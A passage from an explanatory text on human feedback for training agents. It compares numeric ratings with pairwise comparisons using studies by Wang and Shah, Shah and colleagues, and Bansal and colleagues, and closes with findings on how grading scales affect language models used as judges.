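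The gain took much more of the experts' time, about 108 hours for all the comparisons against about 7 for the ratings. An average expert spent over seven hours comparing, while three experts could finish their ratings in about an hour and a half. A ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from the whole panel's comparisons, and a ranking from three experts' ratings correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from the whole panel's ratings. This check favours the ratings somewhat, because three experts make up more of a five-person panel than one does, but it suggests that hiring more raters can produce a stable ranking in less expert time.

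Zhao and colleagues gave the ranking from comparisons a scale by choosing a few paintings near levels 2, 3 and 4 on which the experts' ratings agreed closely. They kept these anchors near their average ratings and let the comparisons determine the order. With the anchors, scores from two ranking methods differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 without them. Someone training a robot could do the same with a handful of runs whose scores everyone accepts.

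### How scores can beat rankings

Contrary to what many researchers believe, Wang and Shah prove that each person's scores can contain useful information beyond their order, even when nothing is known about how raters use the scale.

In the simplest case, two raters each score one of two items, assigned at random. Each rater's scores rise with quality but may otherwise follow any pattern. Since neither rater has scored both items, a method that uses only rankings has to guess which item is better and is right half the time.

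Choosing the item with the higher score is not reliably better than guessing. If A rates run 1 and B rates run 3, the scores are 2 and 8, and the rule correctly picks run 3. If they swap, run 1 gets a 7 and run 3 gets a 6, so the rule picks the worse run. It is right half the time, the same as guessing. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule can beat guessing for every possible pair of raters.

Their solution is to choose the item with the higher score with a probability that grows with the gap $g$ between the scores:

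$$P(\text{choose the higher score}) = \frac{1 + w(g)}{2}, \qquad \text{for example } w(g) = \frac{g}{1+g} .$$

When the scores are 2 and 8, the gap is 6 and the rule chooses the better run about 93% of the time. When the scores are 7 and 6, the gap is 1 and the figure is 25%. The average is about 59%.

The rule works because the larger gap always favors the better run. The better run leads by 6 in one assignment and trails by 1 in the other, for a net lead of 5. This equals the difference between A's own scores for the two runs (4) plus the difference between B's (1). Both differences are positive for any raters who score better runs higher, so the net lead is positive too, and any lead for the worse run must be smaller than the better run's lead in the other assignment.

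Wang and Shah extend the idea to larger groups. When each of many raters scores only one of the two items, choosing the item with the higher average or median still cannot guarantee better results than guessing, but applying the random rule to pairs of scores and taking a majority vote can. When raters score two items each, the program first uses their rankings and then applies the rule to neighbouring items that the rankings leave undecided.

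This protection reduces accuracy when the raters are well calibrated. If both used A's scale, the scores for runs 1 and 3 would be 2 and 6. Choosing the higher score would always be right, but the random rule would be right only 90% of the time. In one of Wang and Shah's simulations, the rule made about 25% fewer errors than guessing when the raters were calibrated, and about 9% fewer when one rater added a point to every score.

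The guarantee also requires that items be assigned at random and that each person's scores match their own ranking. Wang and Shah say the second condition may fail for online workers who spend little time on each answer. The lesson for training agents is that a large gap between scores from different raters deserves more trust than a small one, even when the raters' scales are unknown. Liu and colleagues' labels follow the same principle, becoming more certain as the gap grows.

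### When comparing beats scoring

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, show that asking people for scores instead of comparisons does not always add information, even though a program can always turn scores into an order. They ran seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Some workers gave a number for each item, and others said which of two items had the larger number. The table shows the five tasks with a correct answer, after the researchers converted the scores into comparisons.

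| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors from scores | Time comparing | Time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |

Direct comparisons were more accurate in every task, so people do not seem to compare two items by scoring each in their heads and checking which number is larger. Comparing was also faster, but the times are for the whole task. The comparison version presented the questions in pairs and probably needed fewer answers, which would explain part of the time saved.

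A comparison still conveys less than an accurate score, so the choice depends on how noisy each kind of answer is. Suppose people give $n$ answers about $d$ items. Scores have random errors with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. In a comparison, the person perceives the difference in quality with an error of standard deviation $\sigma_o$ and reports only which item seems better. With scores, the best achievable average squared error per item is $d\sigma_c^2/n$. Shah and colleagues prove that comparisons do better whenever

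$$\sigma_c^2 > \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\sigma_o^2, \qquad \kappa = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right] .$$

$B$ is a limit on how far any item's quality can be from the average, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The condition does not depend on the number of items or answers, as long as there are enough answers.

The factor $\kappa$ becomes very small when the items differ a lot compared with the noise. Everyone then gives the same answer, which shows the order of the items but not the size of the difference. Some disagreement helps in estimating that size, because a 60–40 split indicates a smaller difference than a 90–10 split.

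The theorem's bounds are too conservative to settle most real cases. Since $\kappa$ is never above 1/4, the theorem guarantees an advantage for comparisons only if the noise in scores is at least nine times the noise in comparisons, and for scores only if their noise is below about 1.4% of the noise in comparisons. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend a small trial of both methods on items whose true values are known. For a robot, these could be simulated runs with a known reward.

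They also estimated the actual quantities from the answers of five workers at a time. For city distances, where scoring had produced far more errors, the average squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For spelling mistakes, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.358 and 0.350. Comparisons gave the better ranking in all three tasks they analysed this way.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

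People may also judge by different standards when they rate than when they compare. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of feedback on 500 pairs of answers from a language model. Annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7 or chose between two answers, with "equal" as an option. The researchers combined three people's judgements for each result and converted the ratings into preferences.

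| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Ratings and comparisons agreed | 40.6% |
| One method gave a tie, the other a preference | 45.0% |
| The methods preferred different answers | 14.2% |

The researchers describe this as disagreement in about 60% of cases, but most of it involves ties. The two methods gave opposite preferences for 14% of all pairs, or about a third of those in which both gave a preference. Agreement was still poor, at about 40% of pairs, compared with about 33% expected if the methods had been unrelated but had produced ties and preferences just as often.

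One group of 13 annotators gave the ratings and a different group of 13 made the comparisons, so the figures reflect both the effect of the method and ordinary disagreement between people. That disagreement was large: a fourth annotator's comparisons matched the verdict of the other three only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one of the two judgments was a tie.

Some evidence suggests that the feedback method itself affects judgments. In one case, annotators comparing two answers preferred one because it was dense, while those rating answers separately marked it down for that. Bansal and colleagues also had annotators rate two answers side by side on the same seven-point scale. The preferences implied by these ratings differed from those implied by the separate ratings for 58% of pairs, so seeing a second answer may change what a rating means.

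How well a trained system appears to perform also depends on whether people judge it by rating or by comparing. Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on an AI model's ratings or comparisons, then used each one to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged by comparing, the comparison-based picks improved the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points, and the rating-based picks improved it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the comparison-based picks improved it by 4.3 points and the rating-based picks by 5. Testing a system only with the kind of feedback used to train it may therefore overestimate the advantage of that kind of feedback.

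### AI models as raters

AI models that act as raters are also sensitive to the scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with 12 graduate students and found the closest agreement on a scale from 0 to 5 (an intraclass correlation of 0.85), followed by 0 to 100 (0.84) and 0 to 10 (0.81). All three scales allowed fractions, so the differences came from the range of numbers rather than the number of levels. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten newer models and found that finer scales (0 to 1 and 0 to 100) came slightly closer to human ratings than 1 to 7 or −3 to 3. Changing only the scale moved a model's average rating by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, mainly because models overrated toxicity on the scale from −3 to 3, where they may have read 0 as "neutral".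 Each model also had its own tendency to rate too high or too low, and combining three models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by more than a third. The studies disagree about the best scale, but both give reason not to pool scores from different models or scales without first comparing them on the same items. A shared example can also help, and *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends showing the model an answer that deserves full marks.
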